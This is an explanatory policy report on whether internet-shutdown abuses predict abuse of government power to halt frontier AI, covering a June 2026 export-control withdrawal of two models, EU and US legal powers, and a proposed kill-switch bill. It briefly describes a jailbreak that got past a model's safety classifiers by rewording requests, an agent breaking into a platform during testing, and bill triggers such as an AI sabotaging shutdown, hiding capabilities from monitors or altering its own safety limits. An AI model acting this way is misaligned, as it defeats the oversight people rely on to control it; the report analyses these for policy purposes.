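# Where the internet shutdown analogy breaks down for government power to halt frontier AI

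## What are internet shutdowns and AI halt orders, and why compare them?

An internet shutdown is a deliberate disruption of internet or mobile service by or for a government, affecting anything from one platform or district to a whole country. An AI halt order is a government order to a company to stop, suspend or restrict an artificial intelligence model. Governments present both as safety measures. But many governments have used internet shutdowns against protesters and opposition parties, and critics of halt orders expect governments to use those orders the same way. The strength of that prediction depends on how similar the two powers are.

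### Internet shutdowns

A government usually cannot shut down the internet itself, so it orders internet service providers (ISPs), the companies that connect users to the internet, to do it. An ISP can take its customers offline entirely by withdrawing its routes, the published directions that other networks need to send them traffic. A mobile operator can turn off data service and leave home broadband running. An ISP can also keep the connection up but block a single service, such as a messaging app, or throttle traffic, slowing it until pages barely load. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), the annual report of the digital-rights group Access Now, says that when protests broke out in Tripoli, Libya, in May 2025 and the authorities wanted the internet off, six major carriers turned it off. That summer, authorities in Togo blocked Facebook, Signal, Telegram,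 YouTube and the search engine DuckDuckGo, and also throttled the internet from 9 a.m. to midnight every day from 1 July to 5 September.

Access Now and a coalition that now has more than 366 member organisations have counted internet shutdowns since 2016. Rosson and Anthonio report at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the highest figure so far, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Myanmar (95) and India (65) accounted for about half of the 2025 shutdowns. The total since 2016 is 2,102, including 920 in India, according to The Indian Express' *India recorded 65 internet shutdowns in 2025, highest among democracies* (2026).

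Access Now's figure of 313 is a minimum number of incidents and does not measure how many people lost access or for how long. Access Now expects to miss some cases because it relies on technical measurements, news reports and personal accounts. One entry can also cover many separate cuts. Access Now counts each exam period once, so six entries for Iraq cover 36 nationwide disruptions and another 16 in the Kurdistan region, all meant to stop pupils cheating. Eighteen entries are shutdowns that an outside party imposed on a country or territory, rather than ones a government ordered its own ISPs to carry out.

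### Frontier models and what a halt order asks for

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Training one costs so much that only a few companies do it. Training produces a very large set of numbers called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Running a trained model to produce answers or actions is called inference.

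Most customers of frontier AI companies never hold the model's weights, which the company keeps on its own servers or on servers rented from a cloud provider. Customers send requests to those servers through a website, an app, or an application programming interface (API), which connects their own software to the model. If the company stops inference on those servers, all these customers lose access at once. Open-weight models are the exception, because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and after that no single company can withdraw the model.

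The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill that was still in committee in mid-September, contains an unusually full list of what a government might ask for. Companies with the largest commercial models would have to be able to stop inference, cut off user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. The bill also lists milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving operations that depend on it to an earlier version. A company under an order would have to preserve the weights, so in principle it could restore the model later.

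Under the US AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security would give the halt order and the company would carry it out on its own systems. As Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out, the "kill switch" would not be a button in a government building. An ISP is in much the same position as the company when a ministry tells it to cut mobile data, and this is the most obvious similarity between the two powers.

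### The kill switch, 2010 and 2026

The phrase had a political history before legislators used it for AI. In June 2010 Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced a cybersecurity bill called the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act. Lieberman (2010) told the Senate in *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* that under the bill the President could impose emergency measures on a select group of the most critical infrastructure if there was credible evidence that someone was exploiting a cyber vulnerability or was about to. The measures would lapse within 30 days unless the President extended them, and they had to be the least disruptive that would meet the threat.

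Critics read the same clause as a way to turn off the internet. CNET's *Senators propose granting president emergency Internet power* (2010) reported that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, worried that the emergency powers "include authority to shut down or limit Internet traffic on private systems". Critics had some reason for suspicion, because an earlier proposal from Senators Jay Rockefeller and Olympia Snowe would have let the government order certain networks or websites disconnected. The Lieberman bill's supporters were soon disputing reports that it contained an internet kill switch, according to Federal News Network's *Cybersecurity bill clears Senate hurdle*.

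In reply, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Myth vs. Reality* (2010), a fact sheet that Lieberman and Collins issued, argued that the President already had a "nearly unchecked" power under Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 to close wire communication facilities in a state or threat of war. The sponsors said that a newer law with time limits and notice to Congress would make a President far less likely to use the older one. They added that the bill barred officials from listing a system as critical solely because of activity that the First Amendment protects. The committee approved the bill the next day by unanimous voice vote, as it recorded in *Senators Lieberman, Collins, Carper Highlight Privacy, Civil Liberties Protections in Cybersecurity Legislation*, but the bill never became law.

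*Deliberate Internet Shutdowns* (2025), an essay on Schneier on Security by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Zach Rosson of Access Now, dates the first notable deliberate shutdown to Egypt in 2011, and nearly all other recorded shutdowns came later. People who object to AI halt orders today therefore have evidence that critics of internet shutdown powers lacked in 2010, but all of it is about networks.

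The term "kill switch", which Lieberman and Collins had tried to shake off, came back in 2026. In June a letter from the US Commerce Department led the AI company Anthropic to withdraw two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, worldwide. Small Wars Journal (2026), summarising an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, concluded that the United States now had a "demonstrated kill switch for frontier AI" and no doctrine for when to use it. In July Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran put the term in the title of their own bill.

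Their case for the bill still resembles Lieberman's. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) objects that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June, and proposes a power written for the purpose instead. That is a fair argument for clear rules, but it does not address the worry that officials would bend those rules too.

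Some specialists dislike the image of a kill switch. Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that it is "reductive" to describe such a web of connected technologies as having one switch. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, considers it dangerously unclear who would use the switch, what it would turn off, and when using it would be justified.

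### The argument and the premise it rests on

Put in steps, the argument from the internet to AI is short:

1. Governments with the power to cut networks in the name of safety have used it against dissent.
2. The power to halt frontier AI models is like the power to cut networks in the relevant respects.
3. So governments will abuse the power to halt AI models in the same way.

Abuse here means using a shutdown power for a purpose other than the stated one, or going well beyond what the stated purpose requires. A government abuses the power in the first sense if it cites public safety when it wants to break up a demonstration. Exam shutdowns fit the second sense. The ministry may really want to stop cheating, but that doesn't require what Sudan did in July 2025, when it turned off mobile internet nationwide for part of its exam period during a civil war. An official who halts a harmless model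 because the evidence against it looked convincing has made an honest mistake, perhaps an expensive one, but has not abused the power. Better evidence would have prevented that mistake, but it wouldn't stop an official who wanted a pretext.

The claim about networks is well supported. Rosson and Anthonio link 64 of the shutdowns in 2025, across 19 countries, to protests and political instability, and 12 to elections. Six shutdowns belong to both groups, so the combined total is 70, a little over a fifth of all shutdowns that year. UNESCO, as reported by UN Geneva (2026), likewise says that governments increasingly cut access during protests, elections and crises. When officials acknowledge a shutdown at all, they tend to cite security or public order.

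But this supports only "often", not "usually". The largest group, 125 shutdowns, was tied to armed conflicts, where cutting communications can serve a military aim as well as a political one. Access Now also counts only the times the power was used. It does not count governments that held the power for years without using it, so its data can't show how likely a given government is to abuse it. And about half of the 2025 entries come from Myanmar and India, neither of which is home to the companies that train the leading frontier models. None of this excuses the governments that cut off their critics, but it means the record shows that abuse can happen, and has happened many times, without showing how likely it is in the United States.

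The argument then depends on the second premise, that the two powers are alike in the relevant respects. Both consist of orders to private companies, and officials cite safety for both, but the same is true when a regulator recalls a car or grounds a type of airliner, and few people see a threat to the right of protest in that. The relevant features are the ones that made network shutdowns so useful against dissent: officials could get one quickly, it silenced the people they wanted silenced, and the legal grounds could be stretched to fit. The internet record is a serious warning if AI halts share those features, but otherwise it is little evidence about AI in either direction.

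If the analogy fails, little follows for or against halt orders, because officials might still abuse them in ways that have no parallel in the history of the internet. Two of the concerns critics raised in 2026 are not about silencing protesters and do not depend on the comparison with internet shutdowns. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the measure was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" or to create unforeseen problems than to stop an emergency. His example was companies that meet the government's minimum standard and stop there. Small Wars Journal was concerned about open political antagonism towards one company.

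Defenders of a halt power can dispute the likeness in four respects.

Frontier AI runs through a few companies, while a national network may run through many. Schneier on Security observes that the more centralised a country's internet is, the easier it is to shut down. By the same logic, a government should find it easier to give orders to a handful of AI companies than to many ISPs. Even if this difference between the two cases is real, it may therefore support the critics' concerns rather than ease them.

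An AI halt order can target one model, leaving the company's other models and its rivals' models running. By contrast, when the Taliban government took Afghanistan offline for two days in September 2025, flights stopped, banking broke down and earthquake survivors lost emergency communications. But some internet shutdowns are narrow too. In 2024, Brazil blocked X, formerly Twitter, and left the rest of the internet running. Narrow orders may still do harm, since an official could use one against a particular opponent.

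A trigger is the event or finding that the law requires before an official may give an order. The proposed triggers for AI concern safety and refer to a machine's behaviour, such as loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developer or operator did not intend. No reading of these triggers would cover a street protest. It is much less certain that the wording would constrain an official who both wants the order and decides whether the event has occurred.

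Finally, an AI halt order affects companies more than crowds. An internet shutdown hits people while they are trying to find one another, film the police or learn where the shooting is. Losing a chatbot matters less to a demonstrator who can still send messages. But a halt order may badly hurt the company that made the model, and a government can have political reasons to want that.

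## What happened when the US government cut off two AI models in June 2026?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026, and withdrew both models worldwide that Friday night. The withdrawal followed a report of a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and a letter from the US Commerce Department. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called this the first use of export controls to limit access to an AI model. Commerce lifted the restrictions 18 days later. Anthropic and the government still disagree about how serious the jailbreak was, and lawyers doubt that the letter was legal.

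### From release to withdrawal

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an attacker into a system, better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. It gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5, the public version, had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look like part of a cyberattack. A jailbreak of Fable 5 therefore raised the worry that any customer might get the abilities Anthropic had reserved for its partners.

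Researchers at Amazon found a way round some of these safeguards. By Anthropic's account, their prompts led Fable to identify vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of the findings within three days of the launch, though it is not clear how. In July a House committee asked Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of the model's spread (S&P Global, 2026).

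According to the government, officials then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and he refused. Anthropic has not given its account of the conversation.

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). For four days the public knew its terms mainly from the company's description. Bloomberg then published the text, and News Times carried its report as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that, until further notice, Anthropic must apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. He threatened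 criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

The order was formally a licence requirement, not a shutdown. The export rules define a "foreign person" as someone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or an organisation incorporated outside the United States. In principle, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans at home. But the order took effect immediately, and the company said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. According to LBC, Amazon's cloud service, AWS, which also offered the models, said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions". Anthropic's other models remained available.

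The worldwide withdrawal went further than the letter's wording, but officials probably welcomed it. If the government's account is right, they had already asked Anthropic to take Fable down. Anthropic could obey the order only by withdrawing the model, so the result was the same, whether or not Lutnick's staff planned it.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar and by then co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the fullest statement of the government's case in a post on X on 13 June. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports the post. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had broken through the guardrails that separate Fable from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. He said that the administration asked Amodei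 to fix the flaw or take the model down, and that Amodei put keeping his consumer product on the market ahead of safety. According to Sacks, officials then imposed the export control "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it as soon as Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. He thought a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was serious almost by definition, and said Anthropic had itself lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

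This argument has some merit. Anthropic describes Mythos's abilities as uniquely attractive to malicious actors, and it was offering the same underlying model to the public behind safeguards that it admitted would sometimes fail. An official who learns that the safeguards have failed once doesn't have to wait for a failure that causes damage before acting. The White House may have had another reason. According to Tom's Hardware, Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and feared that it would reverse-engineer the model. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak, and that the company blocks use of its products from inside China.

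Anthropic disputed how much the finding mattered. On 12 June it said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a potential "narrow" jailbreak, which unlocks a particular behaviour, rather than a universal one, which unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities. It had watched a demonstration in which Fable found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It said that other public models could find them without any bypass.

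In later, more specific tests, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all of which it considers less capable than Fable, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tried on the single exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic says it had set Fable's classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, so a jailbreak could get some of those requests through without reaching anything dangerous. It says Amazon's researchers had done this.

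Most of that evidence comes from the company with the most to lose, but some outsiders agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, wrote in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report. Anthropic had given it to her, though she said the company was not paying her, according to an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes. By her account, Fable refused to review some deliberately insecure code for security problems but complied with a differently worded request to repair it. She thought this was what the model should do for defenders.

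Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, had talked to technical staff involved in the dispute. He said the findings did not look unique to Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Axios also reported that the administration was casting Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", which does not address what she said about the code. According to Anthropic, researchers at Commerce's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

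Anthropic has the better evidence on the technical question, but it is incomplete. An attacker can use knowledge of a flaw even if the model found it in order to repair it. Anthropic also compared Fable with weaker models only on the code in Amazon's report, where the weaker models did just as well. On harder code, where weaker models fail, the same technique might have drawn information from Fable that they could not supply. A test on such code could have supported Sacks's claim about a cyber weapon, but he did not offer one in his post. When members of Congress pressed Kessler on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that this was CAISI's job and that the government makes its own independent assessments.

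It's harder to say what Amodei refused. Sacks said his account was what he believed to be true after talking to people inside and outside government, so it is second-hand at best. Anthropic did not address the alleged refusal in either of its statements. Some kind of refusal is likely, because Anthropic plainly thought the finding was too small to justify a recall and kept Fable online until the letter came. But the request to "fix it or withdraw it" may have been less reasonable than it sounds. Moussouris thought that no one could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. If she was right, Anthropic could only have weakened the model or withdrawn it.

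Sacks also denied any connection with Anthropic's earlier clashes with the government. Those clashes included the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reviews.

### Who lost access

Anthropic objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That is probably the number of people who could have used Fable, since the model had been out for only three days. Most of them could return to an older Claude model or switch to a competitor's.

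The Glasswing partners were worse off because they used Mythos 5 to defend systems, a task Anthropic said the model did better than anything else on the market. The withdrawal also weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Rozenshtein pointed out that barring Anthropic's foreign employees from access could also shut out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

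The loudest protest came from cybersecurity specialists. SC Media reported that on 14 June a group organised by Stamos published an open letter, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted more than 40 signatories that evening, and there were nearly 150 two days later. The signatories argued that other leading models had the same issue, so withdrawing Anthropic's would hurt defenders more than attackers. Moussouris, who signed, wrote on her company's site that attackers still had open-weight and foreign models, which the order did not restrict.

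Several signatories run security companies and had an interest in keeping a good tool, but they were also better placed than most people to judge whether the finding was alarming. Stamos worried less about losing these two models than about the precedent, which he took to be that American models "can't do defensive security research". Fear of punishment may lead a company to sell a model that doesn't find bugs.

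### How Commerce lifted the order

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under the full restriction. The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, which makes sense if the government's main concern was who could use the technology.

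A third letter was sent on 30 June to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. A licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to the letter's text in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The wording covers both models without exception, although S&P Global later called this a partial reversal. Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July, nearly 19 days after access ended.

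Lutnick attached commitments to the decision. He wrote that he was lifting the restrictions after Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively, as DW reported from a copy seen by Reuters. Anthropic published a longer list. It had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. It would also:

- give designated government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before broad release;
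- notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- set aside staff and computing power for joint research with the government;
- work with the government and other companies on a voluntary security standard.

Some of this built on existing cooperation, so not everything on the list was given in exchange for getting Fable back. Still, the outcome went beyond fixing a jailbreak. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said on X that his department had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests, which could cover a great deal. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners should get Mythos 5, although it no longer needed a licence to give them access.

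The repair also inconvenienced users. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, roughly as Moussouris had predicted.

### The legal route

Lutnick could act under existing export rules, without a new law or a judge's approval. BIS administers these rules, the Export Administration Regulations, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. They cover physical goods and also "technology", meaning information. BIS can add an item to a public control list or send one company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that a new rule normally requires. BIS had used these letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

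Kessler told the House committee that BIS had not put the June letter through interagency review and did not have to. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review export licence applications, but BIS does not need their formal approval to impose a licence requirement by letter.

Lutnick cited two provisions. One, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), authorises interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Neither depends on how an AI system behaves, unlike the triggers in the AI bills legislators have since proposed.

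*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give the concern about foreign military intelligence a factual basis. But it calls the use of that concern to control access for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, unprecedented. A rule about Chinese and Russian spies does not obviously cover ordinary users from other countries, such as Canada.

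Commerce relied on the deemed-export rule, 15 C.F.R. 734.13(b), to reach foreigners inside the United States. The rule treats a release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country. An export order could therefore apply to a foreign engineer working in Anthropic's US offices.

All of this works only if letting someone use a model counts as exporting or releasing it. Giving someone the model weights probably does count, since the weights are the technology itself. But customers only send prompts to Anthropic's servers and get answers back, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a stretch to treat that as a release of the technology.

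BIS's own record supports the same conclusion. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, it did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export as long as no technology or source code was transferred. In a 2016 rule, it said that potential access to technology is not enough to count as a release. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked that authority.

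Commerce could argue that access to a model begins to look like a slow transfer of the technology if enough of its answers can reproduce much of what it can do. In a technique called distillation, someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this to its models. Harvard Law Review replies that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable version of an ordinary program, even though a determined engineer can work back from it to the source code. On that reasoning, the mere chance of distillation should not turn a chatbot's answers into a controlled release.

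Before the letter was public, Rozenshtein suggested another theory. Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. An answer that helps someone build a tool for cyberattacks might meet that definition, and the company does release its models' answers to users. But Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled items that their answers would help people make.

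Commerce's legal case was therefore strongest for the model weights, where an order would have affected some of Anthropic's staff and almost nobody else. It was much weaker for ordinary users, who were nearly everyone the withdrawal affected. That weakness did not change the outcome in June. Anthropic faced criminal penalties if it misread the law, and it switched the models off within hours.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

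Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company and Anthropic customer, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to building and operating its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also had employees in Canada. It mainly argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export statute. It added that Fable and its outputs might count as "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from the President's emergency economic powers.

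The case was only a week old when Commerce lifted the order, so it doesn't show how fast a court would have acted. Legion then dropped its claims voluntarily, as Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. The suit therefore produced no ruling on whether using a model remotely is an export, and Commerce gave up nothing by lifting the order. Kessler told the House committee that month that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of a model. He was describing what could happen to a developer that ignored the President's executive order of 2 June, under which companies may voluntarily show new models to the government before release.

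### The limits of a single case

Whether the June order was an abuse depends on why officials gave it, and the facts made public so far fit more than one explanation. Officials may have misread an alarming report, understood it and chosen to be overly cautious, or welcomed a reason to act against a company they disliked. Even if Anthropic is right about every technical detail, that shows only that the order was unnecessary, not that officials acted in bad faith. The order's breadth is more suspicious, because it covered every foreign person when the stated risk came from a few countries, but haste could explain that too.

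One order is also too little evidence to judge how often, or when, a government would misuse the power. Access Now's record of internet shutdowns has gaps, but it is long enough to show that shutdowns cluster around protests, elections and wars. Even a full count of orders to AI developers would miss restrictions they accept at the government's request. On 26 June, according to Mayer Brown, another developer limited the first release of its new models to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to.

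Anthropic was also an easy company to order around. It is American, it held the weights on servers it controlled or could give instructions about, and it complied the same evening while saying that the government was wrong. Its compliance is poor evidence of what would happen with a company that refused, a foreign developer, or a model whose weights were already public. The government had to deal with a press that obtained its letter within four days, a customer who could sue, and members of Congress who could question the official in charge. Governments face much less of this pressure in many of the countries that shut down the internet most often.

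The people who lost Fable 5 were programmers, security teams and other customers, and most of them had a substitute. No one was trying to organise a protest with it, so the June order is very little evidence about whether halting a model would help an official silence a crowd.

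## Which laws let a government halt a frontier model?

The Commerce Department relied on an export law in June 2026, and at the beginning of December the United States still had no law written for halting an AI model. The European Union has one in its AI Act. American Presidents also have an older wartime power over communications that might extend to an AI company's data centres. The other measures in this debate are bills, recommendations and amendments, none of which is law.

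### Powers in force in the EU and the US

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, including frontier models. These models can do many kinds of task, and other companies can build them into their own products. Under Article 93, the European Commission may request that a provider, the company that puts the model on the market, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act defines withdrawal and recall for finished AI systems, where withdrawal stops further supply and recall also disables the product for existing users. The power took effect on 2 August 2026 and covers foreign companies that offer their models in the EU.

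If a provider deliberately or negligently fails to comply with the Commission's request, Article 101 allows the Commission to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

Article 93 lets the Commission have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled whenever this is "necessary and appropriate", which is a surprisingly loose condition. To ask a provider to reduce a model's risks, by contrast, the Commission first needs an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models to such things as public health, security or fundamental rights. EU law always requires the Commission to act proportionately, so it probably could not recall a model over missing paperwork, but judges will have to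 work out a limit that the legislators could have written down.

The procedure is slower than the one the US used in June. The Commission's AI Office may begin with a "structured dialogue", and if the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. Article 94 gives the provider the procedural rights of EU product law, so the Commission must give reasons and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply. In an urgent case it can act at once and hear the provider afterwards. A provider can challenge a binding decision in the EU's General Court, but the decision stays in force during the challenge unless the judges suspend it.

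US export-control law is also in force, and the Commerce Department used it for the June 2026 order.

In 2010, Lieberman and Collins called the President's power under Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. 606) "nearly unchecked". Once the President proclaims a state or threat of war involving the United States, he may close "any facility or station for wire communication", have its equipment removed, or put a federal department in control of it, with compensation to the owner. The power lasts until six months after the war or threat ends. Under the statute, Congress can end it sooner by concurrent resolution, which the President does not sign, but the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling in *INS v. Chadha* probably made that route unenforceable.

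Another subsection applies in any national emergency the President proclaims, but it only lets him close radio stations and devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and could serve as navigational aids at more than five miles. Servers emit some radiation, but they aren't used for navigation.

An order against an AI company would therefore depend on what "wire communication" means. The Act's definition covers sending writing, signals, pictures and sounds by wire or cable, along with the facilities, equipment and services "incidental to such transmission". When a President last used the power, in the Second World War, that meant telephone calls and telegrams. Elizabeth Goitein, a specialist in emergency powers at the Brennan Center for Justice, argued in *The Alarming Scope of the President's Emergency Powers* (2019) that a President could now use the same wording to take control of US internet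 traffic.

Goitein was not writing about AI, so applying her reading to a data centre extends it. A government lawyer could call the servers equipment incidental to the transmission, because a customer's prompt and the model's answer travel by cable. The company would reply that the transmission is incidental to the computing, and that Congress gave the President power over companies that carry messages, not over everyone who sends or receives them. The company seems to have the better argument, because the government's reading would make any office with a networked computer a wire communication facility.

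The President might not need to win that argument. If he closed the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world, the model could keep running but customers couldn't reach it. Everything else that depended on those cables would go down too. Closing cables is much closer to what Congress had in mind when it added wire facilities to the President's wartime powers in January 1942. No court has ruled on either use. The law requires war or a threat of war, but the President himself proclaims that one exists.

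### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed proposal is Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act, which the U.S. House of Representatives recorded as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. It was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January. If Congress doesn't, the bill lapses and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

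Lieu's 13 July text for the U.S. House of Representatives defines a "covered technology" as an AI system whose development took more than $100 million of computing power. The Secretary of Homeland Security would calculate that cost from US cloud prices, so a company could not avoid coverage by owning its chips and paying less. A "covered entity" is one that operates such a system, or a product that contains one, and offers it to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar. To qualify, it and its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from that technology in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial use is exempt.

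The revenue test could leave a gap, because the text does not make clear whether "such technology" means an individual model or a company's whole family of models. If it means an individual model, a company's newest product might be outside the law until it had a full year of large sales, since a model released this year earned nothing last year. Under that reading, the law would not have covered Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic withdrew three days after its release. If the term means the whole family, the gap closes.

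The Secretary could settle it, because the bill tells him to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after. He would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the need to cover work relevant to national security, what the models can do, and how developers make their weights available. These factors would not limit his choice, so the two dollar figures are only starting points.

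The bill may also not cover unreleased models. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. That breach, which gave the bill much of its urgency, began in an internal test with a model OpenAI had not released. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers systems a company offers to others and excludes incidents inside structured testing, so it may not apply to the breach.

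The bill would require a covered company to keep the technical ability to carry out every action on its list, from suspending a single account to shutting the system down. A supporter quoted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office argues that "no law guarantees" that developers can do this when a model malfunctions. The requirement would therefore be useful even if no Secretary ever gave an order.

The provision on accounts covers more than emergencies. The company or the Secretary could identify an account as posing a risk of either a covered incident or "a violation of law or the terms of service", and many ordinary customers might fit the second description. The company would only have to be able to suspend these accounts, and the Secretary could order it to do so only after a covered incident.

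**Milder measures.** The bill also names steps short of a shutdown, such as slowing a model or disabling one of its capabilities. When the Secretary writes the rule, he must consider requiring companies to prepare for such a graduated response, but he may decide against it. He must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. A separate clause on emergency orders would bind him more tightly, because it requires the action he orders to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

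**What counts as a covered incident.** Any of four events would do, as long as it happened outside red-teaming (attempts in a controlled environment to make a system misbehave) or other structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
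- the system's concealment of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", meaning the pursuit of an unintended goal.

The text's examples of the last event are a system disobeying instructions where critical infrastructure or another high-stakes matter is involved, changing its own safety restrictions, subverting a monitoring mechanism, or accessing its own weights without authorisation. Only unintended conduct has to reach a minimum level of harm, so a Secretary could act on concealment or loss of control before anyone was hurt. But the Secretary would have to determine that the event had already occurred. A credible risk is enough for the milder measures the Secretary must consider putting in the rule, but not for an emergency order.

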